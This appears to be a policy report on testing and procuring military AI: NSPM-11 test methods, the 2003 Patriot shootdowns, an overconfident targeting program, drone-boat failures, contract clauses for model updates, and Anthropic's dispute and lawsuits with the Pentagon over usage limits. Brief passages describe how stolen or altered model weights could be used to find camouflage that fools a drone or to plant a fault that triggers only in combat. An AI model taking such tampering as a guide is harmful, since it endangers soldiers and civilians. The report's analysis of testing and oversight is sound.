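The standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered were due on 3 October 2026. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence were to submit them for review to the president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director. The order also covers methods for maintaining high-security AI systems and checking that they meet requirements.

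No such methods were public by early December. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued guidance on preparing for and managing AI incidents, which is a different task. Officials may have met the deadline without telling the public, because the White House memorandum allows the methods to be classified and requires publication only "where appropriate".

Kane and Chaudhry criticize NSPM-11 for not identifying an office responsible for making sure that AI is reliable and controllable, and for not directing any money to the work. The first criticism is slightly overstated, since the memorandum names the officials who must write the test methods, though it does not assign anyone to run the tests on each new model. The memorandum also orders a plan that should include an AI test range, which depends on funding from Congress.

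The gap matters because a standard is only as good as the means of checking that systems meet it, as CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues. The article calls for independent evaluation, standard test methods and a dedicated test range, along with the people and computing power to run them.

The government has good reason to keep test data secret, as it already does with the independent sets under Manual 5000.101. An enemy who knew the test questions could look for what they missed, and a supplier could train its model to pass them. The government could still publish its methods, including how many trials a given claim requires and which changes to a model trigger a new test. Suppliers would then know what they had to prove, and outside statisticians could look for mistakes in the methods before the military relied on them.

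## What has testing found, and what happened where it fell short?

Most public evidence on the effect of military testing comes from accident investigations and yearly counts of weapons' test results. Much of it concerns older weapons, and little concerns AI. Officials have often fielded weapons even after testers found serious faults in them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case is the Patriot, an Army missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. Its software used criteria programmed by engineers to tell aircraft from missiles on the radar, rather than learning from examples as modern AI does. But its crews, like an officer with an AI-generated target list, had to decide when to trust the system's output.

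On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an air-defence battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming directly at them. They sent an identification request, got no reply and fired.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) lists eight contributory factors found by a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The software's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried another identification code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was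 still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.

The board thought the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, people decided to fire, and they did so as the Army had taught them, by reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. US Central Command's investigators also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). In the other shootdown, the software mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

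The Patriot did well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged that it stopped eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and US batteries mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, and testers would need some 60,000 trials without a mistake to demonstrate a rate that low. But because there were so few real missiles, the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the US batteries' 11 engagements.

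Testers had found the fault years earlier. In a series of operational tests, the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army neither fully fixed this in later versions nor taught crews about it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on a study of the shootdowns that a general had requested. The team read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train, and later reviewed some 20 years of test reports. Officials assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but Hawley found that no test had checked whether they could. When tests exposed human errors, officials usually dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

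The identification equipment had also performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a lasting repair. The board recommended repairing it, improving the exchange of data between air defence systems and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. It also wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot's main actions, although this would not help a crew that had learned never to question what the screen showed. The change would require new software, displays and training.

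The Army then upgraded the software, partly to prevent more shootdowns, and tested the new version in about 2006. Friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, according to Hawley, and the crews had not reached the standard intended by their training. These human problems were mostly ignored in the request for a materiel release, the Army's decision that equipment is fit to issue. The Army did begin to revise its training and to plan a new command post with more people to judge each engagement.

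Hawley argues in the report that his own field should be taken more seriously, which is a reason for some caution. But he also counts the Army's human-factors specialists among those who missed the problem. The British inquiry supports his main points, including that crews were trained to trust the software.

Better testing alone might not have saved the Tornado, since a working transponder would also have prevented the shootdown. The case is stronger evidence that the software and crew need to be tested together, because separate tests could not show whether the crew would catch the software's errors. Manual 5000.101 now requires testers to check this. Senior review would probably not add another check, because a Patriot battery defending itself against missiles seems to fit Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defence.

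### Software that was confidently wrong

Machine-learning recognition software often attaches a confidence score to each answer, and an officer short of time may rely on that score. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a trial in which the score was badly wrong.

The Air Force gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well in perfect conditions, but a small change made its performance collapse. It was right only about 25% of the time and still reported 90% confidence. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) reproduces remarks in which Simpson called the program "confidently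 wrong" and blamed the training data.

If a headquarters let officers skip the second check on any target that the software scored at 90% or higher, the officers would expect at most ten errors in every 100 such targets. At the 25% accuracy Simpson described, there would be 75.

Testers can catch this by checking the program's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence scores match its actual results. When a well-calibrated program reports 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. The check has to include conditions that differ from the training data, because a program that is well calibrated on familiar pictures can still be far too confident on new ones.

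The 25% figure comes from one general's account of one experiment, and no published test report shows how many pictures it is based on. The weakness was exposed in a trial of an experimental program, although Military Times later wrote that the software scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a failure in the field.

In 2025, an Air Force exercise called DASH-2 gave human staff and AI tools the same kind of problem, which was to plan strikes with a given set of targets, aircraft and weapons. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That makes the AI about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked. If an officer needed four minutes to check each of the ten, the checking alone would take 40 minutes.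 Whether the AI saved time depends on how many of its plans were bad and how quickly staff could spot them, which the speed figures don't measure. A fair test would also count the faults in the human plans.

### How often weapons fail their tests

Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are, so researchers have counted failures in the reports that the operational test office (DOT&E) sends Congress each year on the major weapons it oversees.

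Between 2006 and 2011 the office reported on 52 major systems, and half of them missed their reliability thresholds, such as a required number of hours between breakdowns. All 52 still went into full-rate production, according to *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Cherry, Easterling and colleagues, 2015). The National Academies, which published the full study, warn that unreliable systems can endanger the troops who depend on them. Such systems also need more maintenance and spare parts, and may need an expensive redesign once in service.

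The count suggests that a failed reliability test rarely stopped production. Going ahead can still be reasonable. A radio that breaks down every 80 hours instead of the required 100 may be much better than the old radio, and the threshold may have been too strict. It is less plausible that such reasons applied to all 26 systems that failed.

Another Defense Science Board task force investigated why so many programmes did badly in operational tests. Its main finding was that programmes had largely given up reliability growth over the previous 15 years. In this practice, engineers test a design, find out why it fails, change it and test it again, and they track whether breakdowns become rarer as planned. The task force considered restoring it the most important step.

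This is some of the best evidence that the way the Pentagon develops weapons affects their reliability, because the failures followed the loss of a particular safeguard. It isn't proof, since weapons also became more complex in the same years. The lesson still applies to the timing of tests. Operational tests come late, when redesign is expensive and officials have strong reasons to proceed.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives more recent figures. A system is "effective" if it can carry out its mission in combat, "suitable" if troops can keep it working and use it safely, and "survivable" if it can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

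| Judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The fall in effectiveness may be due to chance. If the underlying rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would be effective about one time in five. The fall in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a result that low only about one time in 17. Four of the seven systems not counted as effective were partially effective, and survivability improved. One year's results cannot show whether faster acquisition is making weapons worse.

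The office also judged the testing itself, and considered it adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is similar to the previous nine years. Testing fell short partly because services fielded systems early without operational testing, and because testers worked with versions that differed from the fielded ones. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office lacked the data for a full assessment.

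Programmes can also move too early from research into development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined the middle tier, the five-year rapid pathway. It reported that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology at the start. GAO also found that some middle-tier programmes were ending without anything the military could field. It recommended that programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

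*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported in December 2025 that GAO had found Pentagon policies did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to testing, and that the services' own policies generally added little. GAO made 13 recommendations, which included involving testers in acquisition strategies and getting continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO mostly compared policies and programme documents with good practice, so its work shows where the rules are weak but does not measure how many faults better rules would have prevented.

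### Autonomous systems in the test reports

Few of the test office's public reports measure how well an AI component works. The reports on uncrewed aircraft and command software mostly describe tests that were done too early, were done on a different version or had not yet happened.

The Navy wanted to use an early assessment of the MQ-25, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft, to support the decision to begin production. The data came from a prototype that Boeing owned, paid for and operated. DOT&E considered this inadequate because the prototype's internal structure, fuel system and communications differed from those of the planned aircraft. Boeing also flew it with its own ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one that the Navy would use, so the flights could not have revealed a flaw in how the planned aircraft communicated with that station.

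During fiscal year 2024, the Air Force released quarterly versions of cloud-based command software that combines data for air defence, but its testers postponed an operational assessment because the software was too immature, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*. Frequent releases suit software, and the postponement may have avoided a wasted test. But if a programme keeps postponing the assessment as it releases new versions, it can put years of work into a design that soldiers have never tried in realistic conditions.

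The Army is developing small drones that other aircraft launch. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System* reports that the Army extended their rapid prototyping from three years to five, with an operational demonstration due in the summer of 2026. The extension delayed the drones but made time for the demonstration, which is how the process should work when a design isn't ready. However, the programme offers little evidence about reliability until the results are public.

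### The drone boats

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly was Replicator, announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap systems within two years. Such a target measures deliveries and gives officials no credit for holding back a drone that needs another month of tests. The clearest public evidence of how such systems fail comes from the Navy's trials of drone boats.

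In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, and its reporter David Jeans drew on accounts from a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

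A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, and the support boat's captain ended up in the water, according to StratNews Global's *US Navy's Drone Fleet To Counter China Faces Major Setbacks*. The trials also suffered from communication failures and human error, according to TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarizes the Reuters report.

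Developers can reasonably answer that trials exist to expose such failures early. A crash between two empty boats costs money, while the same crash beside a crowded harbour could kill people. A company that expects punishment for every accident may choose easy tests and learn less from them. However, this defence is more convincing for the collision than for the accident under tow, which put a person in danger.

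A failed trial makes later boats safer only if engineers find the cause, fix it and repeat the test before the Navy buys or deploys many more. The Army had the Patriot's test results for years and did not fully fix the fault.

The two accidents alone aren't enough to tell how unreliable the boats are, because the failure rate also depends on how many hours they ran. But the collision exposed a problem that testing either company's boat by itself could have missed, since each boat also has to cope with the other's failures. In its 2025 annual report, DOT&E asked for test ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely while instruments record what they do.

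### The school strike in Iran

The mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school is the most serious harm in 2026 that people have linked to military AI, but it is weak evidence about AI testing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, also blames outdated databases and reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. No published official inquiry has shown that inadequate testing of an AI system caused the strike or any other deaths in 2026.

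Testing could still have helped. Testers who examined only the targeting software might have found that it handled its data correctly, because the mistake was already in the data. To test the whole process, they could have included sites whose use had changed and checked whether anyone noticed. Some targeting specialists now hope that software will compare target lists with public maps and flag places that look wrong. That software would need the same test, since officers who relied on it might stop checking the maps themselves.

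### Why nobody can measure the effect of testing

Much of the best evidence is secret. The full version of the Defense Science Board's Patriot report is classified, and so is the Department of War inspector general's report on the Maven targeting system, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. The public entry for the Maven report lists one open recommendation, but the content of that recommendation is classified too, so an outsider can't tell whether the inspectors found a dangerous fault or a minor gap in the paperwork.

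The public record is also unrepresentative. A shootdown leads to boards of inquiry and newspaper articles, but few people hear about a fault that engineers find on a test range and repair the same week. This makes testing look less useful than it is. Secrecy can have the opposite effect by hiding failures in combat. The test office's figures are more systematic, but they mainly cover the largest programmes and those of special interest to Congress or the Pentagon, so a small targeting tool may never appear in them. The office had 173 systems on its list in September 2025.

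Above all, there is no comparison group to show how many accidents operational testing prevents. Researchers would need similar weapons that the military fielded without such testing. Urgent programmes sometimes skip tests, but they also tend to have newer technology and more dangerous missions, so if their weapons failed more often, the missing tests might not be the reason.

The Pentagon could improve on this with information it already produces. Each year the test office sorts its evaluations by whether the testing was adequate. Analysts could follow the systems in each group for several years and compare the groups' failures per hour of use, adjusting for the age of the technology and the type of mission. They would need a reliable count of failures in the field, which the repository in the Senate's defence bill could supply for autonomous weapons.

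## What can a contract require of an AI supplier?

The contract determines how much of the drone's software testers can examine and whether the Army can make the company repair a fault. How much the Army can demand depends largely on the type of contract.

### Four ways to buy the same software

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the most common route for AI is a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 covers products already sold on the open market. It limits officials' power to impose terms that are not customary there, so negotiations start from the supplier's standard licence. Officials can ask for more, but the supplier may refuse or charge extra. According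 to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Part 12 is ill-suited to making a company disclose its training data, audit logs or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Officials have even less room to negotiate when AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, arrives as an upgrade to software they already license, because changing the terms would mean reopening the whole agreement. They can also change little when they order through the Schedule, a set of master contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian agency that buys for the whole government, because they inherit GSA's terms.

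A negotiated contract under FAR Part 15 gives officials the most freedom the FAR allows. It would suit a project in which the Army pays a company to develop the drone's software from scratch. Under long-standing Pentagon rules, the government's rights in custom software depend on who paid to develop it. If the Army paid for everything, it can use, change and share the code as it likes. If the company paid part of the cost, the Army can still let another firm work on the code for government purposes. If the company paid for all of it, the Army can use the software but generally can't give it to a rival to develop further. The Army must also order delivery of materials such as the training photographs, because a right to copy them is of little use while they are only on the company's servers. Part 15 is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI.

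Other transaction agreements are exempt from the FAR, so both sides can negotiate nearly everything. In 2025 the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But the FAR no longer fills gaps in the contract, so if the Army doesn't ask for test access, it has none. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that even the law on contract disputes does not apply, so the parties have to write their own dispute procedure.

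The Army may also buy from a company that did not build the model, as the Pentagon did when it used Claude through Palantir's Maven system. The Army's contract then binds the seller, and a separate commercial agreement determines what the seller can get from the developer. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the government. Under an early GSA draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every government requirement, although its only agreement with that provider was a click-through licence it could not negotiate.

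The routes give the Army these starting positions:

| Route | Data and documentation | Access for testers | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | What other customers get | What the standard licence allows | The supplier's usual notice to customers |
| Negotiated development contract | Rights depend on who paid; the Army must order delivery | The Army can require it before work begins | The Army can require it before work begins |
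| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree |
| Reseller or prime contractor | What the seller can obtain from the developer | May need the developer's consent | Comes after the developer tells the seller |

### Terms that would make a system more reliable

A contract for the drone should set measurable performance requirements for stated conditions. The Army's limit on mistaking civilian lorries for tanks is a good start, but the contract must also specify who measures the error rate and on which pictures, how many mistakes the software may make in the test, and whether the company must repair a failing version at its own expense. Otherwise the company can point to good results on its own pictures.

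Independent testers need access to the version that soldiers will use, not just the one in the company's laboratory. A GSA clause for large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026, includes a right of this kind. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as the supplier has configured it for government users. The supplier must make "best efforts" to provide the tools. The clause applies when GSA's customers buy chatbots, AI agents and similar products, but it doesn't cover the drone's image recognition.

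The contract should also specify what the drone logs, such as the image used to propose each target, the confidence score, the software version and what the operator did. For AI agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of intermediate actions and the sources the agent consulted, but only where the system already records them. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so investigators could use it to establish what an agent did but would still have to work out why.

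A contract that requires incident reporting needs to set a deadline and define an incident. GSA's suppliers have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This requirement might not cover a model that complies with every term and still gives dangerous answers. A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to covering that case. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that large AI contractors would have to report incidents such as stolen model weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of learning that these were material. They would also have to recertify their information at least every 90 days. The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million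 or more, so a small firm that writes targeting software for drones could fall outside it.

The contract should also require the supplier to protect the model weights. An enemy who steals the drone's weights can try thousands of paint patterns on a computer until one hides a tank from the drone, and an intruder who alters the weights can plant a fault that appears only in combat.

Finally, the Army needs a practical way to switch suppliers, or it can't credibly threaten to leave when a product gets worse. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. To avoid this, a contract can require documented interfaces, data in formats that other companies can use, and help during the changeover. GSA's clause requires suppliers to delete government data and custom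 model weights when a contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A buyer who wants to keep using those weights elsewhere must secure a copy before the contract ends.

### A clause for updates

Updates are the hardest problem for a contract. A clause for the drone might read:

> The company will not install a new version of the recognition software on any Army drone until the Army accepts that version in writing. At least 30 days before the planned installation, the company will give the Army a working copy, a list of changes and its own test results. The Army will test the copy on pictures and flights it chooses, and accept or reject it within those 30 days. For one year, the company will keep the previous version ready to restore within 24 hours. If a fault in the current version endangers people, the Army will decide on a repair within three days. The company will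 pay for testing any version the Army rejects.

Suppose an enemy starts hiding tanks under a new kind of netting. The company retrains the software and delivers version 8 on 1 March. The Army uses the test worked out earlier for a limit of one error in a thousand, running version 8 on 4,740 independent pictures of civilian lorries and accepting at most one mistake. Version 8 finds many more of the hidden tanks, but it now mistakes one lorry in 500 for a tank, so it has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. It fails, the Army rejects it, the company pays for the test, and the drones keep version 7.

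The company adds more lorries to the training pictures and delivers version 9 on 25 March. This version misidentifies one lorry in 10,000, so it has about a 92% chance of passing. It passes, does well in flights against netted tanks, and goes onto the drones on 20 April.

In this example the clause keeps a dangerous version out of combat, but for seven weeks the drones keep missing tanks that version 8 would have found. If those tanks are killing soldiers, a commander might reasonably prefer version 8 in an area with no civilian traffic. The Army could accept it for that area alone if the contract allows conditional acceptance.

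A company would probably ask for its software to count as accepted if the Army doesn't respond within 30 days. The Army should refuse, because untested software would then go onto the drones if the test range had a backlog. But the company needs some protection against endless delay, such as payment for its engineers while they wait.

The clause would raise the price. Suppose the company issues four updates a year, each test costs the Army $200,000, and the company charges $100,000 per update to keep the old version ready. The total is $1.2 million a year, or $1,200 per drone for a fleet of 1,000 and $24,000 per drone for a fleet of 50. These figures are invented, but most of the cost would depend on the number of updates rather than the number of drones, so the clause is much harder to justify for a small fleet.

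The requirement would also reduce the number of willing bidders. Frontier laboratories would be the most likely to refuse, since they would have to keep an old version running for a single buyer. Zava reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Claude models in November 2026. That is long enough for a 30-day test, but not for a one-year right to restore the old version.

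GSA requires less. Before replacing a model, a supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. If a change makes a model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the supplier must report it within seven days of identifying the problem. The drone could therefore fly with a worse model for a week before the Army heard about it, and for longer if the supplier was slow to notice. When another company controls the model's retirement, the supplier need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

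### What defence contracts must include now

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to require AI security, but not accuracy, in its contracts. Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must make suppliers follow the framework by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its own addition to the FAR, or by "other similar action".

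The framework must address insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and it must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It protects source code, model weights, training data and the software developers use to evaluate a model. The most capable systems need security similar to that of the government's national security systems. The section applies to companies with a "contract or other agreement", which should include other transaction agreements. Those agreements are outside the ordinary procurement rules, so a DFARS amendment might not reach them, and the Pentagon may need to take "other similar action" to cover the frontier laboratories.

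Security requirements in a contract could prevent failures that an enemy causes deliberately, but they would not stop a well-protected model trained on poor images from mistaking lorries for tanks.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The Pentagon only had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. It must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed, given the January 2026 AI strategy.

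Congress wanted the framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking how well defence contractors protect sensitive information. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finished its rules only in autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon has since suspended the programme's second phase, due on 10 November 2026, while a task force reviews the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). In a procurement memorandum, the Department of Defense (2026) told contracting officers to work with programme offices to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. No DFARS rule to carry out section 1513 appears to have been public by early December.

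An earlier attempt, the Responsible AI Guidelines, dealt more directly with reliability. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published them in November 2021 for its prototype projects. The guidelines turned the Pentagon's ethical principles into questions for companies and programme managers to answer during planning, development and deployment. Before development began, for example, a team had to define the task, choose numerical measures of success and a baseline, consider who might be harmed, and decide who could return the system to an earlier version.

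Asking these questions about the drone would have revealed the missing lorry pictures and the need for a rollback plan before the Army signed a production contract. But the guidelines were not a procurement regulation, and they had no fixed pass marks. Other Pentagon offices could ignore them, and a company had to follow them only if its agreement required it. It is unclear whether the unit still applies them.

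### Does buying AI like office software weaken oversight?

*Buying Blind*, Tillipman's 2026 law review article about corruption risks in federal AI purchases, argues that the government is acquiring AI in ways that weaken its own oversight. As Tillipman explains in Washington Technology, commercial buying means accepting market terms, which rarely give a customer the right to audit the supplier, see how a model works or leave easily. This matters little for a word processor, because the buyer can see what the product does, but a buyer of AI may discover a weakness only after people depend on the system. Tillipman considers this a more serious failure than the better-known disputes over suppliers' limits on military use.

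Companies reply that special terms cost money and keep good products out of government. The law firm Haynes Boone warned that under GSA's first draft, contractors would have to renegotiate their agreements with AI providers, because standard agreements would not meet the government's requirements. The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents contractors, called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In its August comments, PSC (2026) also asked for more time to comply. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the revised draft.

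According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA gave way on several points in its June draft, which narrowed the government's licence, protected trade secrets and gave suppliers a chance to fix a violation before losing the contract. This shows that suppliers have bargaining power even against the whole civilian government, but not that tough terms drive them away. The final clause is too new to tell whether companies have left the Schedule because of it.

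The burden would probably fall hardest on small firms. Microsoft has lawyers who can negotiate with the government and with other AI companies, while the 200-person firm with a click-through licence has to accept its provider's terms. If such firms stop bidding for contracts, the military will have fewer suppliers and less power to demand safety from those that remain.

Tillipman is right about the usual terms, but officials can change them. The government can insist on broader rights to commercial software than the public gets, as a Lawfare article on GSA's first draft notes. Since December 2025, the White House memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has also required agencies to include "Unbiased AI Principles" in every new order for a language model. The memorandum exempts models on national security systems, according to Crowell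 & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers template contract language for these principles, which require models to be truthful, admit uncertainty and avoid partisan bias. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that suppliers must provide enough information for the Pentagon to judge whether they comply. The guidance acknowledges that sellers further from the original developer will usually have less information to provide.

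If the Pentagon can demand documents about a chatbot's political neutrality, it can also demand the chatbot's error rates and notice of updates. The Pentagon's templates already let offices adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The full update clause would waste money on a program that drafts emails, but the Pentagon could require it for software that proposes targets and accept that some companies won't bid.

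## Can a supplier limit how the military uses its model?

A contract can also limit how the buyer uses a model. Until early 2026, the Pentagon used one company's frontier model under terms that prohibited two kinds of military work. The Pentagon's attempt to remove those terms led to two lawsuits.

### The contract and its two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Under the $200 million agreement of July 2025, the Pentagon also began working with Anthropic directly.

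According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the supplier's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see what officers typed into Claude Gov, and it couldn't alter or shut down the model once the Pentagon had it. A built-in monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

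For about two years the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem. During that time, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law allows. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put this wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering guardrails inside the model as well as terms in the contract.

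Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The main argument on surveillance was that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

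On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He nonetheless gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

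Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. Hegseth also told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, although the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

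### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of them.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered section 3252 of the US military code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck down the designation on 27 August. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that no law supported ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. They had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that it might supply a "poisoned"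 update.

The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

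On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. On this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk even if it limits its model openly and with good intentions.

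Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts. Under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

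The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. There is evidence for both findings. Hegseth's ultimatum set only one condition, that Anthropic accept the clause, but the announcement three days later attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology".

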